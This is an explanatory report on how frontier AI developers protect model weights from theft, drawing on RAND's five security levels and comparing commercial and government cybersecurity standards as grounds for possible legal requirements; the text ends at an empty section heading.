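# Cybersecurity Standards for Frontier AI Developers and Legal Requirements to Protect Model Weights

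## What must be protected, and what a security standard is

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who obtains that file can run the model without the company's knowledge or consent. Governments and standards bodies have long published cybersecurity standards, which set out how an organization should protect its computers and data, and auditors certify companies against some of them. The drafters of the common standards were not thinking of AI training, or of a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing one particular file a top priority. People therefore debate which safeguards frontier developers need and whether the law should require them.

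### Weights, checkpoints and algorithmic secrets

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training adjusts these billions of weights a little at a time until the output improves, and their final values encode what the model can do.

The research organization RAND (2024) devoted a study to securing weights because they embody a developer's spending on data, computing power and research. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of layers into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights themselves. RAND put the computing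 cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments; a thousand make about 750 words), so a million words would cost less than $7. These are 2024 figures for 2024 models, but they show roughly how much less it costs to use a model than to make one.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the cluster saves during training so that a run can resume after a failure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that this recovery mechanism is also a portable copy of the model. A checkpoint from late in a run may be nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. If the developer saved it before training the model to refuse dangerous requests, the thief does not have to undo that training.

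Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and design know-how that make one company's models better than another's. They can help a thief build the next model, whereas stolen weights provide the current one. They are also harder to guard than weights. RAND made this point about architecture, which is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know and that one of them could memorize and take elsewhere. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours at full speed, or over nine days if the developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, which gives a defender time to notice the theft.

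Copies of the weights exist in many places. The training cluster holds them in the memory of its chips, and a storage system holds the checkpoints. Inference servers, which run the model for users, also need the weights and may be spread across several data centers, some of them owned by a cloud company. Researchers may keep more copies on development machines for experiments. A developer that sells access to its model cannot keep the only copy offline, because customers expect the service to be available all the time. But RAND noted that most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read the whole file. A developer can therefore reduce the number of readable copies by giving staff an interface that runs the model without giving them the weights.

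Theft of model weights is permanent, unlike much other digital theft. The owner of a stolen access key, for example, can replace it. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that after a wave of break-ins at AI hosting platforms in October 2026, one of them, Northflank, told its customers to assume the worst and replace every credential. In a case that the security firm Wiz traced, thieves made about 800,000 calls through one stolen key in 30 hours, and the calls stopped once the owner fixed the problem. A stolen copy of the weights needs no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off, patch it or log how it is used. Anthropic has banned and reported accounts that used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation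 and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that the company oversees. A thief with the weights is outside that system and can also alter the weights to remove the safety training.

### Distillation and open release

There are other ways to get at a model's abilities, and better locks on the weights stop neither of the two main ones.

In distillation, a company sends a rival's model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Only the answers the rival sells leave its servers, so the imitator has to pay for its own training and ends up with different weights that approximate some of the original's behavior. American developers and officials often complained about this in 2026. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thought direct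 querying might be simple enough to stop, but not the purchase of conversations from third parties. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, even perfect security for the weights would have done little to prevent that progress. The defenses against distillation are controls on the service itself, such as checking who the customers are, limiting how much they can ask, and looking for query patterns that resemble data collection.

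The other route is open release, where the developer deliberately publishes the weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with its Kimi models. RAND observed that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A security requirement takes effect only after the developer has decided to keep a model closed. Whether developers should release weights is a separate policy question. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, conceded that open models carry real risks but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, CBS News reported.

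### The public record of weight theft

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a frontier developer and stealing the weights of a closed model, though some incidents have come close. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

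The closest thing to a weight theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs models for more than 10,000 customers and is not a frontier developer. It suffered two breaches in October. In the first, intruders used internal credentials to access customer accounts. In the second, they entered through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On November 9, Fireworks disclosed that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) links this to the first breach. The Chinese-language *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) mentions unfinished model weights but does not clearly assign them to either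 breach. Criminals therefore apparently reached partly trained weights, though probably not ones that would concern a government.

The case is instructive because the company's account changed. Fireworks published its first notice on October 9, and its bulletin on that breach reported no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. Infobae was still relaying that statement on November 7, two days before the company revised it. The attackers were financially motivated criminals. A spy service would have more reason to stay quiet, because it has no ransom to demand and the stolen copy is worth more while the victim does not know about it. The victim still has the original, so nothing goes missing. A company that does discover the theft may prefer to say nothing unless a law requires it to report.

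The lack of publicly known serious weight thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of at least one such theft at 20 percent, and the chance that any such theft would have become public at 30 percent. Hearing of none should lower the first estimate only to about 15 percent. Both inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true value of the second, which determines how strong the evidence is. Nor is the lack of reports evidence of hidden thefts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is severe for weight theft because the conclusive data would be a theft that nobody can reverse.

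### Who bears the harm

The main economic argument for regulation is that a developer bears only part of the damage when its model weights are stolen or leaked. The developer loses sales and some of its lead over rivals. The rest of the damage falls on others who had no say in its security budget, such as a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help. Economists call this harm to others an externality, and they expect firms to spend too little on preventing it.

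Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the chance of theft over a model's life from 10 percent to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the safeguard saves it $25 million on average, so a sensible firm would not buy it. If the theft would also do $2 billion of harm to others, the safeguard saves the developer and others a combined $125 million on average, so the public would want it in place. More generally, let p(s) be the chance of theft when the firm spends s on security, L the firm's own loss, and H the harm to everyone else. The firm picks the s that minimizes s + p(s)·L, while the public would want the s that minimizes s + p(s)·(L + H). The gap between these two spending levels tends to grow as H increases relative to L.

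However, weights are among the most valuable property these companies own, so the companies have a reason to protect them even without a law. RAND acknowledges that developers have always had a commercial motive to secure their models, and Anthropic says it has made significant investments in protecting its weights. If the developer's own loss in the example above rose to $1.5 billion, the safeguard would save it $75 million, and it would buy the safeguard without being required to.

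This reply works well against competitors and criminals who would resell the model, because there the developer's loss is large. It works less well against a state that wants the model for espionage or weapons research. Such a thief takes few customers away, so L may be modest where H is at its greatest. Strong security also costs more than its invoice. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that withstanding a capable state would mean isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, steps which could slow the development of models, according to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. For a company in a race, a month's delay may weigh more than the security bill. (It is a cost to the public too, if the delayed model would have been useful, and a regulator should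 count it.)

The same report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is probably enough to deter criminals but not enough to stop a state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify this. If true, it is roughly what one would expect from the externality argument. It also fits a simpler explanation, that stopping a determined state is very hard and no company can yet do it. Anthropic believes no leading developer has reached the necessary level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, leans toward the externality explanation and says the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

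The argument for a legal duty therefore looks strong for theft by states but rather weak for ordinary theft. Its strength depends on H, which nobody has measured. H shrinks when openly released models are nearly as capable, because the thief then gains only a few months' advantage over what anyone can download.

### From a control to a legal duty

Security professionals have different terms for the things a law might refer to, and the terms are easy to confuse. One safeguard can illustrate the differences: nobody may copy model weights out of storage without a second person's approval.

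A control is a single safeguard, such as requiring a second employee to approve any copying of model weights. An engineer asks to copy a checkpoint to a named machine and gives a reason. The storage system holds the request until a second employee approves it, then permits copying that file to that machine for a few hours. It records the request and approval in a log that neither employee can edit. This stops a lone disgruntled employee or a hacker with one employee's password, but not two people who collude or an administrator who can turn the check off.

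Organizations rarely choose controls one at a time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and a companion document, SP 800-53B, with preselected sets, called baselines, for systems of different sensitivity. Drafters include two-person approval in a baseline if they think every system of that sensitivity needs it. A general baseline might require it for changes to administrators' rights and include nothing about model weights, because few organizations have weights worth stealing.

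An overlay adapts a catalogue or baseline to a particular use. For an AI cluster, it would list weights and checkpoints as files that can be copied only with two people's approval. It would also have to define copying, because training runs save checkpoints automatically and two people can't approve each one. A workable overlay would probably let two people approve a route once, such as from cluster to storage, and require new approval for any new destination. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends building overlays on NIST's high-impact baseline. It argues that without something like this, developers either treat their clusters like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls.

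A standard is a document published by a recognized body, with wording stable enough for different companies and auditors to work from the same text. It may contain a baseline or be an overlay. A developer's internal policy is not a standard, even if it includes the same sentence about two approvers, because the developer can rewrite it at any time.

Certification is an outside assessor's statement that a company meets a standard, for a defined set of systems and at a given time. To check two-person approval for copying the weights, the assessor would read the policy and check that each request in a sample from the log has two names on it. A clean result does not rule out another copy of the weights on a server outside the defined set, where one person can take it alone.

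None of this binds a company that has not agreed to it. Two-person approval becomes a legal duty when a statute, regulation or contract requires the developer to maintain it and sets a consequence for failing to do so. Lawmakers can name the safeguard or require compliance with a standard that contains it. They can also require a result, such as preventing any single employee from taking the weights, and let the company choose the means. Under such a rule, a developer could drop the second approver if it can show that another safeguard achieves the required result.

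## RAND's five security levels

A law that requires a result, such as preventing theft of the weights, must specify which attackers the safeguards have to stop. Safeguards that stop a hobbyist do little against a spy service, and no company can afford to protect every file against one. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a scale for this, grading attackers from OC1 to OC5 (operational capacity) and defenses from SL1 to SL5 (security level). A system at SL3 should stop attackers up to OC3. Other projects have since built on the scheme. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its name from the top level, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to algorithmic secrets.

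### How RAND derived the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and combined the interviews with the public record of real attacks. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in national security, and most of the others came from the security industry or had previously worked at AI companies.

*Securing AI Model Weights* first grades attackers by operational capacity (OC). OC1 is roughly what one person with limited expertise could do in several days with up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional working alone for several weeks with up to $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. It also includes insiders, who have far less money and skill but start with access. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hackers, which the top countries can run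 more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most, with resources equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, plus access that the state has built up over decades.

The dollar figures probably understate what attackers in the top grades can do. A state that already has the tools and staff pays much less for one more operation than an outsider starting from nothing would, and RAND warns against judging security by the cost of building an attack from scratch.

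RAND then listed 38 possible routes to the weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorized code, misusing real credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example through a less protected copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other indirect access to data or networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people. The list also includes distillation, although it doesn't involve stealing the weights file.

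RAND listed an attack vector if it found a real attack that had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. It also included a few vectors because several experts testified to real cases that are not public. Readers can't check those cases, but leaving the vectors out would have biased the list toward publicly known attacks. Many of the national security experts said that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew about.

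The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They were asked to imagine an average technology company with only widely available defenses. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The published scores are a rough midpoint of the experts' opinions rather than a calculated average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

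Finally, RAND used the scores to assign defenses to security levels. A defense against an attack vector enters at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. For example, if a form of physical entry scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five grades of attacker (invented numbers), the defense against it would enter at SL4, and a company aiming for SL3 could leave it out. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, for instance to add redundancy, so the scores alone do not determine the final lists.

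The estimates agreed much more on OC1 to OC3 than on the state attackers above them. They also varied little on digital intrusion but a great deal on physical entry, suppliers and human intelligence. They are therefore least reliable for theft by states, where the economic case for a legal duty is strongest. RAND puts the number of attack vectors that only states can use at eight in its analysis and "about a dozen" in its introduction. There is probably a real boundary between SL3 and SL4, but nobody has located it precisely.

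### What each level requires

For each level, RAND provides a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures it estimates a system at that level needs. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Basic encryption of the weights; multifactor login; a log of which accounts accessed the weights |
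| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; controls on stray copies; a penetration test by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through interfaces that resist copying; two people approve changes to sensitive code; background checks and an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Weights on physically separate systems; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that decrypt the weights only inside a protected area (confidential computing) |
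| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on an isolated network or inside tamperproof hardware; nobody works with the system alone; software and hardware only from exceptionally trusted sources |

SL2 is mostly ordinary good security practice applied everywhere. Its threat model leaves out insiders, a large gap because RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

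SL3 fixes this weakness largely by limiting what employees can do. RAND offers several kinds of interface to the weights. Researchers might use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run any code they like on a server whose total output per year is less than 1 percent of the weights' size, or work freely on an isolated machine in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work inside), give researchers full access to the weights and would have to change.

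The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces make the number somewhat less important, since a researcher who can run experiments without reading the weight file adds less risk.

### The jumps to SL4 and SL5

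Up to SL3, a company can rely heavily on software. At SL4, RAND stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, because it expects state attackers to know of many flaws that vendors don't. An intruder who controls a server can switch off a software limit on outgoing data but can't exceed the physical capacity of a low-bandwidth cable. For SL4, RAND would also raise the security team from at least two dozen people (or 5 percent of headcount, if larger) to about 100. At least ten of them, up from one, should have hands-on experience with state-level attacks. The team could also veto product decisions. Standard cloud services probably could not meet the storage requirements, though a more customized service might.

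RAND suggests limiting outgoing data by capping the output of all network connections at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes (some 260 words of plain text) a second. That might be enough for a lightly used server, but it is far too little for a data center that serves the public. RAND says setting the threshold needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about the idea, with some calling such limits incredibly useful and cheap and others calling them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

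An SL4 system still has a few closely guarded connections to the outside. At SL5, RAND wants training and much of the research done on a completely isolated network. But customers need answers from the model, so RAND proposes a new device for commercial use, modeled on hardware security modules, the sealed units that hold cryptographic keys. The device would store the weights, run the model and allow limited further training, but have no function for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no existing version, and it left open how many such devices could work together fast enough to run a large model.

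RAND (2024) said that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. It estimated that the critical measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and said it was unclear whether anyone would do the work unprompted. So a developer that waits until its model needs SL5 will have started years too late. RAND generally advises finishing one level before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for measures with long lead times. It thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, such as centralizing copies of the weights and reducing the number of people with access, within about a year.

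SL5 will also likely need help from the national security community, because a company can't easily find out whether a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated a chip supplier or whether someone is trying to recruit one of its engineers. RAND therefore looks to government agencies for lists of trusted suppliers, advice on tamperproof enclosures and counterintelligence support for staff.

### Ordinary standards inside the levels

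RAND defines its levels partly by reference to existing standards, requiring the safeguards but not certification. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent ones. That standard covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes controls comparable to FedRAMP High, the high-impact baseline in the US government's program for approving cloud services. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most closely held top-secret information.

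A company that meets SP 800-171 has therefore covered one item on the SL3 list, but it may still let hundreds of researchers copy the weights.

A company that has put every measure on the SL3 list in place might still not be at SL3. RAND defines a level by whether the system can likely stop a given attacker, and the list is only an estimate of what that takes. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are better evidence that a company falls short of a level than that it has reached one. A company that lacks many of the SL3 measures, with nothing comparable in their place, is probably below SL3.

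A thief needs only one route to the weights. Excellent network security does not compensate for a weak door or a bribable administrator, and one forgotten copy on a research server can make the other protections useless. The scores behind RAND's lists date from 2024. If new tools let ten people do what used to take a hundred, attackers move up a grade while the lists stay the same.

Some of the numbers also look too loose to serve as legal limits. At SL5, RAND would let up to 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network in transfers that several people have approved. But it also advises developers to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, since a thief could use less precise weights or only part of the model. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes or less, which could leave within two months unless the people approving the transfers noticed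 the theft. RAND also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic hardware that has only four levels. These faults are small in a research study, but they would carry over into any law that copied the list.

Redundancy is even harder to verify. RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of beating each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of beating all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. A 5 percent chance of an event that defeats every layer at once, such as a corrupt senior administrator or a flaw in a chip that all the layers use, raises the total risk with eight layers to 5.4 percent, and adding more layers cannot bring it below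 5 percent. In general, the total risk is c + (1 − c)qⁿ, where c is the chance of a common failure, q the chance of beating one layer and n the number of layers. An assessor can count the layers, and RAND wants each one tested separately, but such tests may miss a common failure.

### Whether any system can be state-proof

RAND says that a system at each of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. This is a weaker claim than "state-proof", as people sometimes describe SL5.

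One participant in an online forum defined security as "state-proof" if it has an 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing a Chinese operation, ranked among that country's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year, from stealing the weights over two years. The remaining 10 to 20 percent chance of theft grows to between 27 and 49 percent over six years if the attacker keeps trying and the risk stays constant. The chance that at least one of three developers loses its weights within two years is also 27 to 49 percent, if each faces such an operation and their risks are independent. The definition is clear, but "state-proof" is a misleading name for security with this much risk.

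A critic who claimed long experience in formal security work replied that no security is state-proof. The critic argued that RAND's measures do not cover many standard spy techniques and would not protect a file in regular use from a state attacker for two years. The critic also predicted that companies would never accept the isolation and supplier rules, and would instead adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Another complaint was that documents defining security levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy, when even a perfectly enforced policy may be the wrong one.

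The complaint about policy is right about checklists, because a developer could enforce two-person approval flawlessly and still lose its weights through a route that no rule covers. The complaint is less fair to RAND's definitions, which are about attackers, and RAND also wants outside teams to look for routes the developer has missed. The problem arises when a company says it is "at SL4" and means that it has completed the list.

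The prediction about weak substitutes also seems plausible. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and a company under commercial pressure has a strong reason to look for less disruptive alternatives.

The evidence does not show that nothing would work against an OC5 operation. Some experts told RAND that the SL3 measures would be sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. There is little public evidence to settle the disagreement, because such operations are few and mostly secret, and no test team can imitate 1,000 people with a billion dollars. For the same reasons, nobody could show that a system had reached the figure of 80 to 90 percent rather than, say, 60 percent. The definition is still useful as a goal because it specifies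 an attacker, a period and a tolerable risk, but an auditor could not certify that a system meets it. It also leaves out the developer's own government. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and it expects developers to have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

Strong security can be worth having even if a top-priority (OC5) operation would eventually get through. The most capable states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful at OC5. If only an OC5 operation can reach the weights, a state that wants them has to give up some other target. That may be enough to deter it from going after most models, but probably not one it considers decisive.

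## What common security standards require

RAND first specifies an attacker, then identifies the safeguards needed against it. Most standards that auditors check companies against start from a list of safeguards or the company's own assessment of its risks, and don't specify an attacker. The few designed to defend against foreign states cover US government information, which usually doesn't include a developer's weights.

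### Standards that let the company choose the scope

Businesses that buy software services often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report includes security, and the seller chooses whether to add the others. The seller also chooses what the auditor examines, because AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) can apply to an entire company or to a single subsidiary or division.

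The company describes the chosen system, states its commitments to customers, and selects controls to meet them. The auditor then tests the controls against the criteria. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, features a good control might have. A company doesn't have to address every point if its controls materially meet the criterion, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Companies often advertise either report as a certificate, though strictly it isn't one.

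*Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*, by the accounting firm BDO, explains that SOC 2 reports concern a company's own service commitments. This makes them poorly suited to addressing weight theft. Customers want their data to stay private and the service to keep running, and weight theft need not affect either. The people who read the report therefore have little reason to ask about weights, and most of the people a theft would harm never see the report.

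ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the procedures a company uses to find its risks, decide how to handle them and check that it has done so. Companies had until October 31, 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. Clause 4.3, as reproduced by the consultancy High Table, requires the company itself to "determine the boundaries and applicability" of the system. ISO/IEC (2022) allows no exceptions to clauses 4 to 10, which cover matters such as leadership, risk assessment and internal audits. An annex lists 93 safeguards, called controls, and the company can leave out any of them if it justifies the omission in a document called the Statement of Applicability, as the certification body PECB explains.

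An outside certification body audits the system and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks in between. A company that lists foreign intelligence services among its risks must decide how to respond, but the responsible manager may choose to accept the risk. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have quite different safeguards.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) is looser still. It lists desirable outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of all hardware, under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). A company writes one profile of the outcomes it achieves now and another of those it wants, then works on the gap. It chooses the scope and the target itself, and NIST offers no certificate. The framework can help a board understand its security team's plans, but a company can truthfully say it follows the framework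 with almost any level of security.

### NIST's catalogue and its three baselines

SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision with an update in 2025, is much more specific. It contains over a thousand controls and variations on them, and NIST offers three baseline sets of controls: low, moderate and high. An organization separately rates the harm it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability on the same scale, then uses the baseline that matches its highest rating. A developer might rate theft from its training cluster as high, tampering as high and an outage as moderate, and the cluster would then need the high baseline.

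The organization then adapts the baseline to its system, which NIST calls tailoring. It can add controls, remove inapplicable ones, substitute compensating controls, and set values the baseline leaves blank, such as how many days an unused account may stay open. It must record its reasons for removing a control, and a responsible official must approve them. Federal agencies must use the baselines. Assessors test the controls, and a senior official then accepts the remaining risk and authorizes the system to operate. The main documents are a security plan, an assessment report and the authorization. Private companies can use the same material voluntarily, without an outside assessor.

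In NIST's baselines, "high" refers to the damage a loss would cause, not the attacker's skill. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists insider threats and advanced persistent threats among the conditions that no baseline addresses. Advanced persistent threats are well-resourced attackers, typically states, that pursue a target repeatedly over a long period and adapt to its defenses. NIST expects organizations facing these threats to need additional controls from its catalogue, such as two-person approval, which no baseline includes.

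A developer that adopted the high baseline unchanged would therefore not address the two kinds of attacker that matter most for weights, states and insiders. The Foundation for American Innovation's proposed AI overlay on that baseline would have to add defenses against both, as well as adapt existing controls for AI hardware. Much of the necessary material is in the catalogue, but it still has to be selected.

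### Standards for government contractors

SP 800-171 is for companies that hold controlled unclassified information, such as a technical drawing for a military aircraft, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to protect. The current Revision 3, from May 2024, has 97 requirements. According to Summit 7's *What is NIST 800-171?*, NIST derived them from the moderate baseline, keeping the 156 of its 287 controls that it considered directly relevant to confidentiality. The standard therefore starts from a baseline that doesn't address advanced persistent threats or insiders.

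NIST applies the requirements to every component that processes, stores or transmits controlled unclassified information, and to every component that protects those. A company can reduce the scope by isolating the information on separate machines, which NIST encourages because it saves money without weakening the protection. The weights of a commercial model are not normally controlled unclassified information, so a developer with a defense contract could comply fully and do nothing to protect its weights. The scope clause would work well for weights if "model weights" replaced "controlled unclassified information". The requirements would then cover even a forgotten copy on a research server, and the company couldn't choose to leave it out.

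SP 800-172 supplements these requirements for information tied to a critical program or other high-value asset. NIST finalized Revision 3 on May 13, 2026. SP 800-172 is the only standard in the NIST series described here that focuses mainly on advanced persistent threats. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) lets federal agencies select which requirements to apply, and no agency is expected to select them all. The law firm Wiley counts 80 new controls in the revision, many of them about suppliers (*Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, 2026).

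The September 2025 draft by Ross and Pillitteri assumes that a state may break in despite the best safeguards, so it combines barriers with ways of limiting the damage. Companies would keep sensitive data in isolated storage, periodically rebuild systems from a known clean state, and plant decoys to expose or mislead intruders. For model weights, limiting the damage works only until an intruder has copied the complete set out of the company's systems.

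The draft also includes two-person approval, but for actions that the agency or the company defines. NIST leaves such definitions blank, and if no agency fills them in, the company must. A developer could complete the requirement with "copying any checkpoint" or with "deleting backups", even though requiring approval to delete backups would do nothing to prevent theft.

### FedRAMP and CMMC

Two federal schemes make compliance with NIST's standards a condition of sale.

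FedRAMP covers cloud services that federal agencies buy. It takes NIST's low, moderate and high baselines and adds controls for cloud computing. In the traditional route, the provider defines the service's security boundary, an accredited outside assessor tests the controls, and an agency official uses the results to decide whether to authorize the service. The provider then has to keep reporting on its security. Since 2025 FedRAMP has also been testing a route called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. An AI developer can obtain authorization for the service through which agencies query its model. The boundary would include the servers that run the model for agencies but need not include the training cluster or researchers' copies of the weights, so those copies could have much weaker protection than the ones on servers that meet FedRAMP High.

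The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to the department's contractors and has three levels. Level 1 requires basic safeguards, which the company assesses itself. Level 2 consists of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 Revision 2, and the contract determines whether the company assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor. Level 3 requires a Level 2 certification, 24 controls from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172, and an assessment by a government team.

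CMMC still uses the previous edition of both standards. Contractors have to meet the revision named in their contracts, as the compliance vendor ComplianceForge points out. The Defense Department plans further rulemaking before it adopts the new editions. This gives companies a stable target, but it can take years for new defenses against state attackers to be required in the contracts where they are needed.

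Both schemes have real sanctions, because a company without the right status can lose the sale. But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out that procurement conditions bind only developers that choose to sell to the government, and that very strict conditions may deter some of them. A developer with large consumer revenue could forgo government sales.

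### Rules for classified systems

Companies that handle classified information follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), a federal regulation. A company can be cleared only if its work requires access and a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The government also checks whether foreign owners could influence the company. Employees who will see the information need personal clearances, for which investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Non-citizens are generally ineligible. The company must also run an insider threat program. For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks compliance.

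CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, covers the government's national security systems, including classified ones. CNSS (2022) adopts NIST's catalogue but sets its own baseline assumptions, which do include insiders and advanced persistent threats. It also rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. This would suit a training cluster, which could then have strong protection against theft without equally strong protection against outages.

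Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's level for cloud services that hold secret information. *SL5 Control Catalog*, a draft set of controls for frontier AI, describes it as a stack of FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information, and additional controls called FedRAMP+. Where two of these conflict, the later one prevails. The draft starts from Impact Level 6, changes some selections, and adds new controls. These changes suggest that rules for secret government data would not be enough by themselves to protect an AI developer from a state.

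Intelligence Community Directive 705 governs rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. The directive and its technical specifications cover walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing and portable electronics. Where the risk justifies it, they also call for shielding against emanations, the faint signals that leak from equipment and can reveal what it is processing. An intelligence agency's accrediting official must approve each room. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, data center standards rarely recommend adequate protection against emanations.

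Together, these rules require government-vetted staff, separate networks and shielded rooms, which the commercial standards mostly do not. RAND's SL5 calls for all of this or something close to it. A developer can copy some of the rules, for example by building a room to the same specifications or disconnecting a research network from the internet.

But much of the system works only if the government takes part. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, which is not normally true of weights a company trained for its own business. Without classified work, the company has no sponsor for its clearance and no agency to accredit its rooms. A private background check cannot draw on intelligence files. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting and penetration testing, which would fill part of this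 gap without classifying anything.

The other obstacles are practical. A citizenship rule would exclude the many foreign researchers whom frontier developers employ. A classified network cannot connect to the public internet, so a developer could train a model on one but would still have to move the finished weights to servers that customers can reach. Clearances also do not reliably stop insiders. Edward Snowden had one when he copied large numbers of National Security Agency documents.

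### A certificate for the wrong system

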